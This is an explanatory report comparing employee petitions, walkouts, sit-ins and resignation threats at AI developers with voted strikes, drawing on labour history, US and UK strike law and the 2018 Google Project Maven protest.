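# Staff walkouts and mass resignation threats at AI developers as a check on deployment, compared with voted strikes

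## Walkouts and voted strikes in labour history

In a strike, employees collectively refuse to work to press their employer for a concession. In the familiar modern form, a trade union calls the strike after its members have voted for it and the employer has had some warning. Since 2018, employees of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies that build large AI systems have signed petitions, refused assignments, walked out for an afternoon, occupied executives' offices, resigned, and threatened to resign together, nearly always without a union or a ballot. Many wanted to change a deployment decision, which is a developer's choice to release a model, use it internally, or supply it to a customer for a given use.

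Workers in other trades tried most of these methods long ago. The historical record includes figures on how often workers strike without authorisation, and a few well-documented cases in which they stopped work because of what the product was for rather than what they earned.

### The forms of action

The least risky form is the petition, in which staff sign a demand and carry on working. Refusing a task is riskier because the manager knows who refused. A walkout is a collective stoppage that staff, unionised or not, begin without a formal ballot, and it puts their pay and perhaps their jobs at risk. In a sit-in, staff who have stopped work also occupy the employer's premises, which adds the risk of arrest. A resignation threat is a signed statement that staff will or may leave unless the employer meets a demand. Signers lose little at first, but if the employer refuses, they must give up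 either their jobs or their credibility. Resignation itself gives up the job. This report uses "collective exit" to mean staff leaving together or credibly threatening to.

The voted strike comes last, though its place is debatable. A union calls one after its members approve it in a ballot. Strikers normally expect to keep their jobs, but they may go without wages for a long time. Gallagher (2023), in *Organising to win*, studied a dispute in which British Airways cabin crew struck on 85 days in 2017.

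Four questions separate these forms better than cost does.

| Form | Vote beforehand? | Notice to the employer? | Withdrawal of labour | Who can call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | No | The petition is the notice | None | Each signer, individually |
| Refusal of a task | No | Rarely | Temporary, one task only | Each person who refuses |
| Walkout | No formal ballot | Sometimes | Temporary | Nobody, for the group as a whole |
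| Sit-in | No | Rarely | Temporary | The occupiers, unless police remove them |
| Resignation threat | No, only signatures | The letter is the notice | None, or permanent if signers carry it out | Each signer, individually |
| Resignation | No | Whatever the contract requires | Permanent | Nobody, short of rehiring |
| Voted strike | Yes | Usually | Temporary | The union |

Real disputes do not always fit a single row of the table. An unofficial strike, or wildcat strike, is a stoppage by workers who have a union but act without its authorisation, and some wildcat strikers hold their own votes. "Ballot" here means a strike ballot. In a recognition ballot, workers decide only whether a union may bargain for them, and a yes vote does not authorise a stoppage. Legal protection varies widely between forms of action, and a vote alone does not secure it.

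The two best-known AI cases were neither walkouts nor strikes by these definitions. In 2018, Google staff petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which the company supplied image-recognition software, and about a dozen resigned. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the company's staff signed a threat to resign, but they stayed when he returned.

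*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, supplied the usual terms for two ways people respond when they are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Petitions, walkouts and strikes are all voice, even when everyone stops work, because the participants intend to keep their jobs. Hirschman observed that the possibility of leaving gives a complaint more force, but that where leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first and the organisation loses its most persistent critics. Staff who sign a resignation threat are trying to get the leverage of exit without leaving. If they do resign over a contract, the next such contract may be easier to sign because fewer objectors remain.

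### Strikes without authorisation

AI staff who act without a strike vote are not departing from a historical norm. In Britain in the 1960s, even strikes with union approval were the exception. A Royal Commission under Lord Donovan found that about 95 per cent of stoppages were unofficial, according to the summary in *Report of the Royal Commission on Trade Unions and Employers Association (Donovan)* (1968). *In Place of Strife* (1969), by the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, gave government figures for 1964 to 1967 that showed a yearly average of 2,233 stoppages, of which 2,125 were unofficial and 82 official.

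By Castle's figures, though, the average official strike led to the loss of about 7,800 working days, against about 870 for an unofficial one. Official strikers stayed out for seven and a half days on average, and unofficial strikers for fewer than three. Official strikes therefore accounted for a quarter of the days lost, although they made up under 4 per cent of stoppages.

In a Commons debate (Hansard, 1968), the Labour MP Stanley Orme disputed the figure of 95 per cent for unofficial strikes, because unions made many disputes official later, or paid strike benefit without doing so. This is a fair objection to the label, since the figure partly reflected how slowly unions responded to their members. But even in those disputes, people stopped work first, and authorisation came afterwards if it came at all. Official strikes had not necessarily been voted on either. The law did not then require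 a ballot, and the Donovan Commission considered and rejected making strike ballots compulsory. It regarded unofficial strikes as a symptom of bad bargaining arrangements, and more than 40 per cent of stoppages concerned matters such as discipline, dismissals and working arrangements, which tend to arise suddenly in a single workplace.

In *Wildcat strike*, the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner (1954) studied a stoppage at a rural gypsum plant in the United States. The teaching case *Wildcat strikes at the Gypsum Plant* describes a workplace that ran on long-standing informal routines, with lenient managers and workers who gave a fair day's work in return. Gouldner argued that newer managers broke this unwritten bargain by enforcing rules their predecessors had let slide. The men had no accepted way to complain about this. A union can negotiate over wages, but it cannot easily file a grievance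 over the loss of a leniency that was never in the contract. One strike cannot support a general theory, but this one suggests that workers with a functioning union might bypass it when formal procedures do not handle their kind of complaint. Those procedures often do not handle objections to a customer or a weapon either.

### What a ballot does

New York letter carriers voted to start the US postal strike of March 1970 but ended it without a vote, so it is unusually easy to see what the vote contributed. Congress set postal pay, and the law forbade federal employees to strike. The Postal Record's *the Great Postal strike* (2020) recounts that strikers risked losing their jobs and pensions, and faced fines of $1,000 and up to a year in prison. On 12 March, a House committee approved a pay bill that the carriers thought inadequate, and members of the New York branch of the National Association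 of Letter Carriers (NALC) shouted down their own president and demanded a strike vote. Five days later they voted to strike, by 1,555 to 1,055 according to NALC's *A Strike Is Called*.

This ballot was a poor measure of support. About 36 per cent of the branch's 7,200 members voted, and about 22 per cent of the membership voted yes. The branch officers, who opposed a strike, had set up only six voting booths and challenged people's credentials at the door. One member who was there guessed that more than a thousand carriers gave up and went home.

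Almost every carrier in the branch followed the result and stayed out, including those who had voted no and those who had not voted. More than 25,000 clerks and drivers from another union refused to cross the picket lines, although they could not hold their own vote for another three weeks. Shared anger about pay surely explains some of this. But the previous July, carriers and clerks at two post offices in the same city, both in the Bronx, had called in sick over the same grievance without any branch vote. Managers suspended 88 of them, most for two weeks, and the action spread no further. Resentment grew over the eight months between the two episodes, so the ballot cannot explain the whole difference. It did give workers elsewhere a decision to honour, which the sick-out had not.

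Gallagher found something similar at British Airways under much stricter rules. Under the Trade Union Act 2016, a British strike ballot was valid only if at least half of the eligible members voted, a test the New York carriers would have failed by a wide margin. Parliament meant to make strikes harder, but Gallagher concluded that the threshold pushed union organisers to reach more members and made strikes look more legitimate. The finding about legitimacy may partly reflect how the dispute's organisers saw themselves, since Gallagher relied heavily on interviews with them. The effect on turnout is easier to believe, because a union that missed the threshold could not lawfully strike.

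A ballot also gives the employer warning. In New York the pickets were out about an hour after the count, but the postal authorities had known for five days that the vote was coming. Managers can use that time to prepare substitutes or make an offer, an opportunity they lose when workers walk out without a ballot.

### Speed, and the trouble with ending it

Within five days the postal strike had spread to more than 200,000 of the country's 739,000 postal workers, at 671 post offices. NALC's national president, James Rademacher, refused to make the strike official because he feared the government would bankrupt the union and jail its officers. On 20 March he persuaded the presidents of the largest branches to accept a return to work and five days of talks, but fewer than 60 of the about 200 branches on strike went back. President Nixon then sent 25,000 soldiers into New York to handle the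 mail, but they moved very little.

The strike in New York finally ended when branch officers told the carriers that the union and the administration had reached an agreement meeting nearly every demand. There was no such agreement, only the union's own list of proposals, and NALC leaves open whether the officers lied or misunderstood. The carriers never voted to return. In the talks that followed, the unions still won a 14 per cent pay rise in two stages, and in August Congress passed a law giving postal workers full collective bargaining. But for a week the government could not negotiate with anyone able to get the strikers back to work, and the strikers had no reliable way to learn what they had won.

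More recent British cases show the advantages of having no leader. In 2009 construction workers at the Lindsey oil refinery walked out unofficially. Farrell argues in *The Death (and Rebirth) of the British Wildcat Strike* that the employer struggled to pick out organisers to discipline because there were no obvious ones. When almost 700 workers were sacked in a second dispute that June, some 3,000 people at other energy sites walked out in sympathy. All the sacked workers got their jobs back or were offered another. The GMB union negotiated the deal but was not liable for walkouts it had not called. Spontaneous action is much stronger with a union available to negotiate than it is alone.

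Amazon's British warehouse workers had no recognised union in August 2022, when the company offered them a rise of 35p an hour. Farrell counts at least 22 stoppages and slowdowns in eight days. They spread and faded quickly, although they did bring in union members, and Farrell thinks unofficial action tends to die out without money and legal help. Employers can also benefit from having a union involved. Paul Atkinson, a consultant who once dealt with a wildcat stoppage of 1,500 people on an oil rig, told Raconteur that a union at least gives managers someone experienced to negotiate with. The union had not known about that stoppage, and stepped in to settle it once it found out.

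### Stopping work over what the work is for

Most of these disputes were over pay or working conditions. Workers have less often refused work because they objected to its purpose, but two such refusals from around 1970 are especially well documented.

In the autumn of 1968, three physics graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) discussed what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the Vietnam War ended. By the time professors joined, the plan had shrunk to a one-day stoppage. One of the three recalled in Inside Higher Ed that faculty members disliked the word "strike", and that when the magazine *Science* used it in a headline, three eminent professors wrote in to deny that it was one. The faculty statement, preserved as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968), asked colleagues to stop research on 4 March 1969 and spend the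 day publicly discussing the military uses of science.

By the four questions, this was a walkout with several weeks' notice and no vote. The organisers avoided a vote because they did not want to make the faculty choose sides. Murray Eden, an engineering professor who signed the statement, admits in the historical introduction to *March 4* (Allen 1970) that as a result nobody knew how much support they had beyond the 48 original signers. In February sympathetic colleagues proposed a truce in which the organisers would drop the stoppage and MIT's president might declare an official day of discussion. The steering committee was well into bargaining before it recognised that it had no authority to negotiate for the signers and had not consulted the students whose idea the stoppage was. The talks collapsed, and the stoppage went ahead.

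Eden acknowledged that halting basic research might embarrass a government but had little economic effect, and that the industries supplying the war would not be noticeably affected in the short run. The March protest's most durable product was the Union of Concerned Scientists. About a year later, MIT announced that it would give up the Draper Laboratory, the main target of the students' criticism. The review in Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power* warns against crediting the March protest for this decision, since administrators began to consider it seriously only after students tried to storm the building later that spring.

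Workers at the Rolls-Royce aero-engine plant in East Kilbride, near Glasgow, had physical possession of something their customer needed, which the MIT scientists did not. The plant overhauled engines for the Chilean air force's Hawker Hunter jets, which fired rockets into the presidential palace in September 1973 during the coup that brought Augusto Pinochet to power. Three days after the coup, the plant's shop stewards, the elected union representatives on the factory floor, passed a resolution condemning it. In March 1974 an inspector, Bob Fulton, saw from a job card that an engine belonged to Chile and refused to work on it. The Herald reports that a colleague, Stuart Barr, wrote "black" on the main components, a sign to union members not to touch them.

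Nobody held a strike ballot, but the refusal soon went from a private act to a collective one. *No Truck with the Chilean Junta!* (Jones, 2014) shows how the works committee, elected by the unions' members, adopted it on the basis of the September resolution and informed the management. A meeting of the whole factory later endorsed it. The mandate therefore came partly before the act and partly after it, from a body that could speak for everyone.

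The refusal was also narrow, as the plant's roughly 3,000 workers kept servicing all other customers' engines. Jones found that none of them lost hours or were penalised. Managers warned that Chile might sue and that jobs could suffer, but they did not force the issue. It helped that every shop-floor worker belonged to a union, the state owned the company, and a Labour government had just taken office. Overhauling this type of engine meant stripping it completely, which took a lot of skilled labour, although there was talk of a Rolls-Royce subsidiary in Brazil taking over the contract. The engineering union gave no official backing for some months, and its head later pressed the workers to stop. They eventually agreed to let the engines sit outside, where they rusted from 1975.

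The workers did not choose how their boycott ended. In July 1978 four engines were still at the plant in defiance of a court order, according to an MP's question in Hansard (1978). The Cabinet had decided to license their export, a decision another MP protested against in Hansard (1978), and soon afterwards lorries took them away at night with a police escort. The boycott clearly kept those engines out of Chilean hands for four years, but its effect on the regime is less certain. In the documentary *Nae Pasaran*, a Chilean air force general says that the boycott left the regime for a time without planes that could fly. However, this is one officer's recollection some forty years later, and only a handful of engines were missing.

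## What the law protects when staff stop work over a product's use

The East Kilbride managers chose not to dismiss the workers who refused to work on the engines, but no court had upheld the workers' right to refuse. When an employer does dismiss people for stopping work, their legal position depends on how and why they stopped. American law protects many ways of stopping work but may not protect stoppages over a product's use. British law is strict about both the method and the reason, with an odd exception when none of the strikers belongs to a union.

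### An unannounced walkout in Baltimore

The main American protection is section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers most private-sector employees when they act together to bargain with their employer or for "other mutual aid or protection". Lawyers call this protected concerted activity, and an employer who punishes it commits an unfair labour practice. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, hears complaints and can order the employer to reinstate workers with back pay. Section 7 does not require a union, a vote or a warning, and the workers in the leading case had none of these.

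On 5 January 1959, the main furnace at a Baltimore aluminium company was broken and the temperature outside was 11 degrees Fahrenheit (about minus 12 Celsius). Several of the eight machinists on the day shift had complained about the cold before. Their foreman said that if they had any guts they would go home, and after a short discussion seven of the eight did. By nine o'clock the company's president had ordered them fired for leaving without permission.

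A federal appeals court sided with the company because the men had given it no chance to avoid the stoppage by making a concession. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962). The machinists had no representative, so in the Court's words "they had to speak for themselves as best they could", and they did not need to present a specific demand before leaving. The company's rule against leaving without permission made no difference, since such a rule would let an employer forbid any stoppage. It also did not matter that the company was already trying to repair the furnace, because the Court does not consider whether a walkout was reasonable when deciding whether a labour dispute exists.

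Federal law has no general rule that private-sector workers must vote before they strike. Many unions hold a vote because their own constitutions require one. An AI developer's staff can therefore walk out for an afternoon without a vote or notice and keep their legal protection, provided the law covers the issue they are protesting. But the remedy is slow. The machinists waited more than three years for the final ruling, and after that long it would be too late to reverse most deployment decisions.

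### How a union contract can narrow the right

Unionised staff can be less free to walk out than staff with no union. American unions commonly promise not to strike while a contract is in force, in return for arbitration of disputes. Under the Washington Aluminum ruling, section 7 does not cover stoppages that breach a contract. However, courts generally hold that an ordinary no-strike clause does not waive the right to strike over serious unfair labour practices, and a 1947 statute allows employees to stop work in good faith over abnormally dangerous conditions. That statute covers only danger at their own workplace, so it would not help engineers who feared what a model might do to the public.

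A union also has the exclusive right to bargain for the people it represents, which limits what they can do on their own. In the late 1960s Black employees at the Emporium, a San Francisco department store, complained of racial discrimination in assignments and promotions. Their union pursued the complaint through the contract's grievance procedure. Some of them thought this inadequate and wanted to deal with the company's president directly, so they picketed the store and handed out leaflets urging customers to stay away. The company fired two of them. In *Emporium Capwell* (1975) the Supreme Court held that section 7 did not protect this attempt to bargain separately, despite the seriousness of the complaint. Ballotpedia's *Emporium Capwell Co. v. Western Addition Community Organization et al* records the vote as 8 to 1. Section 7 probably would not protect a dissident group of unionised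 AI engineers who tried to negotiate their own terms on military work.

Unions face a further restriction when they object to whom an employer does business with. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the longshoremen's union told its members to stop handling Soviet cargo. An American importer of Soviet wood products sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the boycott was unlawful because it put pressure on a neutral company over someone else's conduct. The union's political motive was no defence. A union that struck to make an AI developer drop a customer could face a similar argument. The ban applies to unions and their agents, so staff who organised themselves informally might not be covered.

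Two months later, in another case from the same boycott, the Court held that federal judges could not order the longshoremen back to work while an arbitrator considered whether they had broken their no-strike promise. Even a politically motivated stoppage counted as a labour dispute for that purpose. An American employer will therefore find it hard to get a court order stopping a political walkout, but may be free to dismiss the people who take part.

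### Whether an objection to use counts as "mutual aid or protection"

Unlike the machinists, who wanted a warmer workshop for themselves, staff who object to a weapons contract or an unsafe release are mostly worried about other people. No Supreme Court decision settles whether section 7 covers them. The closest guidance comes from *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). Employees of a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter at the plant in their own time. One part urged employees to oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which weakened unions, to the state constitution. Another criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, although the employees all earned more than the proposed minimum already. The company objected that it controlled neither matter.

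The Court ruled for the employees. It held that the law protects efforts to improve their lot as employees through legislatures, courts and other channels outside the workplace, and that calling a subject political does not by itself remove that protection. But it added that at some point the link to employees' own interests becomes too "attenuated" for protection, and that some conduct may be "purely political". It left the Board to draw the line case by case.

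The paper company could not change the minimum wage, which plainly affected its workers as workers. By contrast, an AI developer has complete control over whether it signs a military contract, but the consequences fall mainly on people outside the company. The best argument for protection is that what people have to build is part of their job. An engineer who joined to work on search and now faces discipline for refusing to work on targeting has a personal stake in the assignment. But nearly every business decision changes somebody's work, so this argument could turn any disagreement with management into a labour dispute.

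In 2004, two nurses at a New York nursing home, the Waters of Orchard Park, lost a case before the National Labor Relations Board after phoning a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The Board held that section 7 did not cover them because they were worried about the residents and had not complained about their own conditions. By the same reasoning, safety researchers who walked out to protect a model's users would have a weak claim to protection unless they could connect the walkout to their own treatment at work.

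The form of a protest can matter even when its subject qualifies for protection. In a footnote to its *Eastex* opinion, the Court noted that permissible methods "may well depend on the object of the activity". It quoted a law review article by Julius Getman, who found the case for denying protection to economic pressure more convincing when the employer has no interest in or control over the subject. This reasoning favours AI staff, because their employer can grant what they are asking for. In 2008 the Board's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, issued guidance treating political advocacy in people's own time much more favourably than stopping work for it. Under that guidance, an employer could apply its ordinary attendance rules to a stoppage. A petition is therefore safer than a walkout over the same contract, even if the company has the power to make the change staff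 want.

Staff also risk dismissal when they criticise the product itself. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a dispute with their station, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Court later distinguished that case in *Washington Aluminum*, describing the technicians' conduct as disloyal and unnecessary to their legitimate campaign. Researchers who told the press that their employer's model was dangerous, without raising a grievance about their own work, would look much like the technicians. Whistleblower law might protect them, depending on what they disclosed and to whom, but it gives no general right to strike.

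Recent cases suggest that the law is more likely to protect an ethical protest when staff can tie it to a workplace complaint. In 2020 Amazon fired two designers who had led employee criticism of its climate record and had then spoken up for warehouse workers during the pandemic. The Board's staff found merit in their complaint, but Amazon settled in 2021, so nobody ruled on whether the climate campaign alone would have been protected. In 2024 the Board decided in favour of a Home Depot employee in Minnesota who had written "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) on a work apron, because it treated the letters as a continuation of earlier complaints about racism in the store. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in November 2025, holding that special circumstances, including how close the store was to where police had murdered George Floyd, justified the company's ban.

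None of these cases concerned a stoppage over how a customer would use a product. Staff who ask for the right to decline an assignment, or for notice of what their work is for, have a better claim to legal protection than staff who ask only that the company cancel the customer's contract. Their claim is better still if they walk out because the company punished a colleague for objecting, since that is a familiar employment grievance.

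### People and methods outside the American protection

Section 7 does not cover supervisors, including anyone who uses independent judgement to assign, discipline or responsibly direct other employees in the employer's interest. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who shape and carry out company policy. Neither exclusion depends on job title alone, so a senior engineer with no real authority over others may be protected. But at an AI developer the exclusions probably apply to many of the people whose departure would harm the company most, such as research directors and heads of safety teams. If a research director and a junior colleague sign the same letter, the company may be free to dismiss the director but not the colleague.

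American law also gives less protection to refusing one task than to refusing all work. When employees stay on the job and on the payroll but choose which duties to perform, the Board generally regards this as an unprotected partial strike. Under American law, the inspector at East Kilbride who refused to work on a single Chilean engine would have been better protected if the whole factory had walked out, assuming that the subject of the protest qualified.

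The law protects sit-ins only weakly. In 1939 the Supreme Court held that Fansteel, a metals company near Chicago, could dismiss workers who had seized two of its buildings, even though Fansteel had itself broken labour law. The National Labor Relations Board has sometimes protected short, peaceful stoppages on the premises, particularly where employees were trying to present a grievance and left when told to. Occupying an executive's office is much harder to defend. Google dismissed employees after sit-ins in 2024, and Microsoft did the same in 2025.

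Since 1938 American employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over economic demands, even when the strike is fully protected. The strikers remain employees and have a claim to suitable vacancies as they arise, but the employer need not dismiss the replacements to make room. People who strike over the employer's unfair labour practices can reclaim their jobs. The risk of replacement hardly matters in a two-hour walkout, because the employer has no time to recruit anyone, but it would matter a great deal in a strike that lasted for months.

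The Board generally cannot restore the job of someone who resigns voluntarily. The exception is constructive discharge, where the employer forces an employee to choose between the job and a protected right. The Board applied this exception in the Home Depot case because the employee had left after refusing to remove the letters, but the appeals court's ruling undid that result too. A joint threat to resign has no special status. As with a petition, whether section 7 covers it would depend partly on its subject.

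### Ballot, notice and dismissal in Britain

British law gives strikers no free-standing right like the one in section 7. A strike normally breaches each striker's employment contract, and a union that calls one commits a civil wrong by inducing the breach. Section 219 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects the union from a lawsuit if the strike concerns a trade dispute and the union has followed the rules on ballots and notice. If the union has not followed those rules, the employer can ask a court for an injunction to stop the strike, as the Court of Appeal explained in a judgment published by the National Archives.

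Under section 238A of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, employees who take industrial action are protected against dismissal only if section 219 protects the union's call for that action. If the union calls action over a subject the law does not cover, or makes a serious mistake with the ballot, both the union and its members lose their protection.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 loosened the procedure without abolishing it. In December 2026 a union has to take the following steps.

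1. It identifies a dispute between workers and their own employer that qualifies as a trade dispute.
2. It gives the employer a week's notice before the ballot opens, according to Acas' *The law on industrial action*, guidance from Britain's public conciliation service.
3. It invites every eligible member to vote. Since 25 August 2026, as Brightmine's *Electronic and workplace balloting for industrial action* notes, members have been able to vote online or at work as well as by post.
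4. It wins a majority on a turnout of at least 50 per cent.
5. It tells its members and the employer the result, then gives the employer ten days' notice of the strike.

A strike ballot is now valid for 12 months instead of six, the notice period has fallen from 14 days to ten, and the extra 40 per cent threshold for important public services is gone. The *Employment Rights Act tracker* from CMS, a law firm, dates these changes to 18 February 2026. The 50 per cent turnout rule, which Gallagher credited with making organisers at British Airways reach more members, is still in force. Parliament has voted to repeal it, but the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, says the government has set no date.

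The two notice periods total 17 days, not counting the time for voting. In that time a developer can train staff for a handover, sign a contract or release a model. A union that already has a mandate needs to give only the ten days' notice, so staff who expect a dispute over deployment would benefit from a standing mandate, if they could find a lawful subject to ballot on.

Those who do comply now have better protection than before. Until February 2026, automatic protection from dismissal normally ended after 12 weeks. Employees now have it however long the strike lasts, according to the government's *Trade union requirements*. Employers could also punish lawful strikers in ways short of dismissal, a gap the UK Supreme Court exposed in 2024 in *Secretary of State for Business and Trade v Mercer*. The new section 236A closes that gap where the employer's sole or main purpose is to penalise,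 prevent or deter the action, according to the UK government's *Protection from detriments for taking industrial action*.

Ministers chose a general ban on punishing workers for striking, with an exception for deductions from wages, after considering a closed list of forbidden punishments (UK Labour Law Blog, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *All detrimental treatment for striking to be banned* (2026) gives the start date as 30 October 2026. Under the ban, a company still does not have to pay staff for time on strike, but it cannot deny a researcher a promotion as punishment for a lawful strike.

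### Unofficial action and the non-union exception

Staff who stop work without a ballot face different rules, and "unofficial" has more than one meaning. Acas uses it for any action outside the legal rules, including a strike that a union calls without a ballot. The statutory meaning that applies to dismissal is narrower. Brightmine's *Industrial action dismissals (2)* separates protected action, official but unprotected action, and unofficial action. A strike that a union authorises without a valid ballot is official but unprotected.

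Section 237 of the 1992 Act bars employees from claiming unfair dismissal if they were taking part in unofficial industrial action when dismissed. Action is unofficial when union members take part and none of their unions has authorised or endorsed it. Non-members who join the action also lose the right to claim. If no participant belongs to a union, the action does not count as unofficial.

A hundred engineers with no union members among them can walk out of an AI company's London office without triggering section 237. If one colleague who belongs to a union joins them, and the union has not backed the action, the section applies to all 101. Union membership unconnected with the job does not count, so an engineer who belongs to the Musicians' Union because of a weekend band would not trigger the section. A member who leaves the union during the walkout still counts as a member.

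A union can also withdraw its backing. It must write to the members involved, with a warning, reproduced in the Local Government Association's *Law and trade disputes*, that anyone dismissed while taking unofficial action "will have no right to claim unfair dismissal". The action becomes unofficial after the end of the next working day. If a union disowns a walkout to protect its own funds, members who stay out past that point have less protection against dismissal than staff in a workplace with no union.

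The non-union exception is still much weaker than section 7. It lets dismissed staff take a claim to a tribunal but does not make the dismissal unfair. Another section of the Act generally bars the claim if the employer dismisses everyone at the site who is taking part and rehires none of them within three months. If the employer dismisses only the organisers, they can still bring a claim. A company that depends on a few hundred specialists may not realistically be able to dismiss them all, so in practice the rule protects them more than it protects staff who are easy to replace.

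Section 237 applies only to people who are taking part in unofficial action when they are dismissed. Someone who has returned from a two-hour walkout can normally bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim if they have enough service, although a tribunal may decide that the employer acted fairly. The section also allows certain claims by people dismissed during unofficial action, including claims for dismissal over whistleblowing or some health and safety reasons. A researcher sacked mainly for a protected disclosure can therefore still bring a claim, even if they had also walked out.

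The health and safety exception may cover AI staff who refuse work that endangers the public. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken that he thought unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the "other persons" whom employees may act to protect from danger could include the public. But the employee must reasonably believe that the danger is serious and imminent. Bad chicken about to be served to a customer easily meets that test, but a model that might help somebody build a weapon next year probably does not. Staff who knew of a specific and immediate hazard would have a stronger case.

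### BBC v Hearn and the trade dispute test

Even a properly run ballot does not protect a strike unless the dispute relates "wholly or mainly" to matters listed in section 244 of the 1992 Act. According to Thompsons' *P v NASUWT [2003] UKHL 8 (House of Lords)*, a summary by a trade union law firm, these include terms and conditions of employment, physical working conditions and the allocation of work. The safety or morality of a product is not on the list.

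The case closest to a dispute over an AI contract is *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977). The BBC planned to broadcast the Cup Final via a satellite over the Indian Ocean, which would let viewers in South Africa receive it. Members of the broadcasting staff's union, which opposed apartheid, threatened to refuse to transmit the signal. The Court of Appeal granted the BBC an injunction. It held that this was not a trade dispute, because the staff had objected to who would watch the match and had made no demand about their terms of employment.

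Lord Denning, the senior judge, then suggested how the union might have created a trade dispute. It could have asked for a clause, or an understood condition, that its members did not have to work on broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had refused to agree or negotiate, Denning said, "that might be a trade dispute". The broadcast and the moral objection would have been the same, but the demand would have concerned the employees' own duties.

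Later judges accepted the case's broad reading of "terms and conditions" but were wary of this suggestion. In 1978 tug crews at Milford Haven refused to help a tanker leave port until its owners met the demands of an international transport workers' federation. The owners paid $80,000 and later sued to recover $6,480 of it, a contribution to the federation's welfare fund. In *Universe Tankships* (1982), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that the demand for this contribution was not connected with the tanker crew's terms of employment. According to the summary of *Universe Tankships Inc of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation*, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one connected with terms of employment "by insisting that the employer inserts appropriate terms into the contracts of ...".

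The statute has also become tighter since Denning spoke. A dispute then had only to be "connected with" a listed subject, but now it must relate "wholly or mainly" to one. Telecommunications engineers lost under the newer test in *Mercury Communications v Scott-Garner*, reported in 1984. They had refused to connect a private competitor to British Telecom's network and said they feared for their jobs, but the Court of Appeal thought the dispute was mainly a campaign against the government's policy of opening up the market.

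Unions have won other cases. In 2001, Westminster council planned to transfer an advice unit with 75 staff to a private company, and a judge blocked a strike because the dispute seemed to be mostly about public policy. The Court of Appeal disagreed and allowed the strike, the Law Gazette's *Employment* reported. The staff wanted to keep working for the council, which was a matter of their own employment whatever they thought of privatisation.

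In 2003 the House of Lords ruled that teachers had a trade dispute when they voted to refuse to teach a disruptive pupil whose expulsion the school's governors had reversed. The dispute qualified because it was over whether the teachers had to obey the headmaster's instruction to teach him. According to Daniel Barnett Employment Law (2003), the union kept its immunity despite an accidental and immaterial failure in the balloting.

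The teachers' case is the most helpful precedent for engineers who refuse an assignment, because they too would be disputing an instruction about what work to do. But the teachers had to face the pupil, while engineers on a weapons project would mainly be objecting to its effects on strangers. A court would look at the substance of the dispute, including what the staff had said in their letters and leaflets. If those called for the company to cancel a contract, a late request for an opt-out clause would look like the device Lord Cross warned about. A union that had sought a right of refusal from the start, and would accept it even if the contract went ahead, would have a much better case. This distinction also matters for staff at Google DeepMind in London, who have sought union recognition partly over military work.

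In British law, a trade dispute must be between workers and their own employer. Staff at one AI company who stopped work to support staff at another would be taking secondary action, and a union that called it would lose its immunity. American law is broader, since section 7 can cover support for another company's employees.

Germany is stricter still, because its courts generally treat a strike as lawful only if a union leads it to win something that a collective agreement can regulate. Employees who walk out without a union, or to change government policy, cannot rely on a right to strike.

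The American column below applies if the participants are not supervisors or managers, no union contract restricts them, and the issue they raise counts as mutual aid or protection. It remains doubtful whether an objection to a product's use meets that last condition.

| Form of action | United States | United Kingdom, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Section 7 protects signers, unless the content is disloyal | No strike-law protection; ordinary dismissal and whistleblowing rules apply |
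| Refusal of a task | Usually none, if people keep working and drawing pay | As for a voted strike if a union has held a valid ballot; otherwise as for a walkout |
| Walkout | Section 7 protects participants, with no vote or notice | With no union members taking part, a claim is possible if the employer dismisses selectively; with members acting without authorisation, section 237 bars most claims |
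| Sit-in | Weak; usually none for occupying premises or refusing to leave | As for a walkout, with no right to occupy the premises |
| Resignation threat | Uncertain; depends partly on the subject | No strike-law protection; ordinary dismissal rules apply |
| Resignation | None, unless the employer forced the choice unlawfully | None, unless the employer's serious breach of contract justified leaving |
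| Voted strike | Section 7 protects strikers, but the employer can permanently replace those with economic demands | Protection from dismissal and other punishment if the subject, ballot and notice all qualify |

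## Google and Project Maven, 2018

The Project Maven protests hardly tested these legal rules, because Google's staff mostly petitioned and argued, and very few stopped work. Google still gave up the contract, and campaigners at AI companies have been trying to repeat that result since.

### What Maven did and what Google supplied

By 2017 American military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April of that year so that software could go through the footage first. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the article by Conger and Cameron that broke the story of Google's involvement, described a system that would detect vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories and could track people as they came and went from different places. Analysts would then review whatever the software flagged. This work was connected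 to bombing, though by several steps. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon wanted technology to help analysts target air strikes against the Islamic State more accurately.

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 under an 18-month contract, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. A Google spokesperson said the company was providing access to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data and for "non-offensive uses only". If Google had provided nothing else, its withdrawal would have made little difference because, as Gizmodo pointed out, the military could have kept using the software without Google's help.

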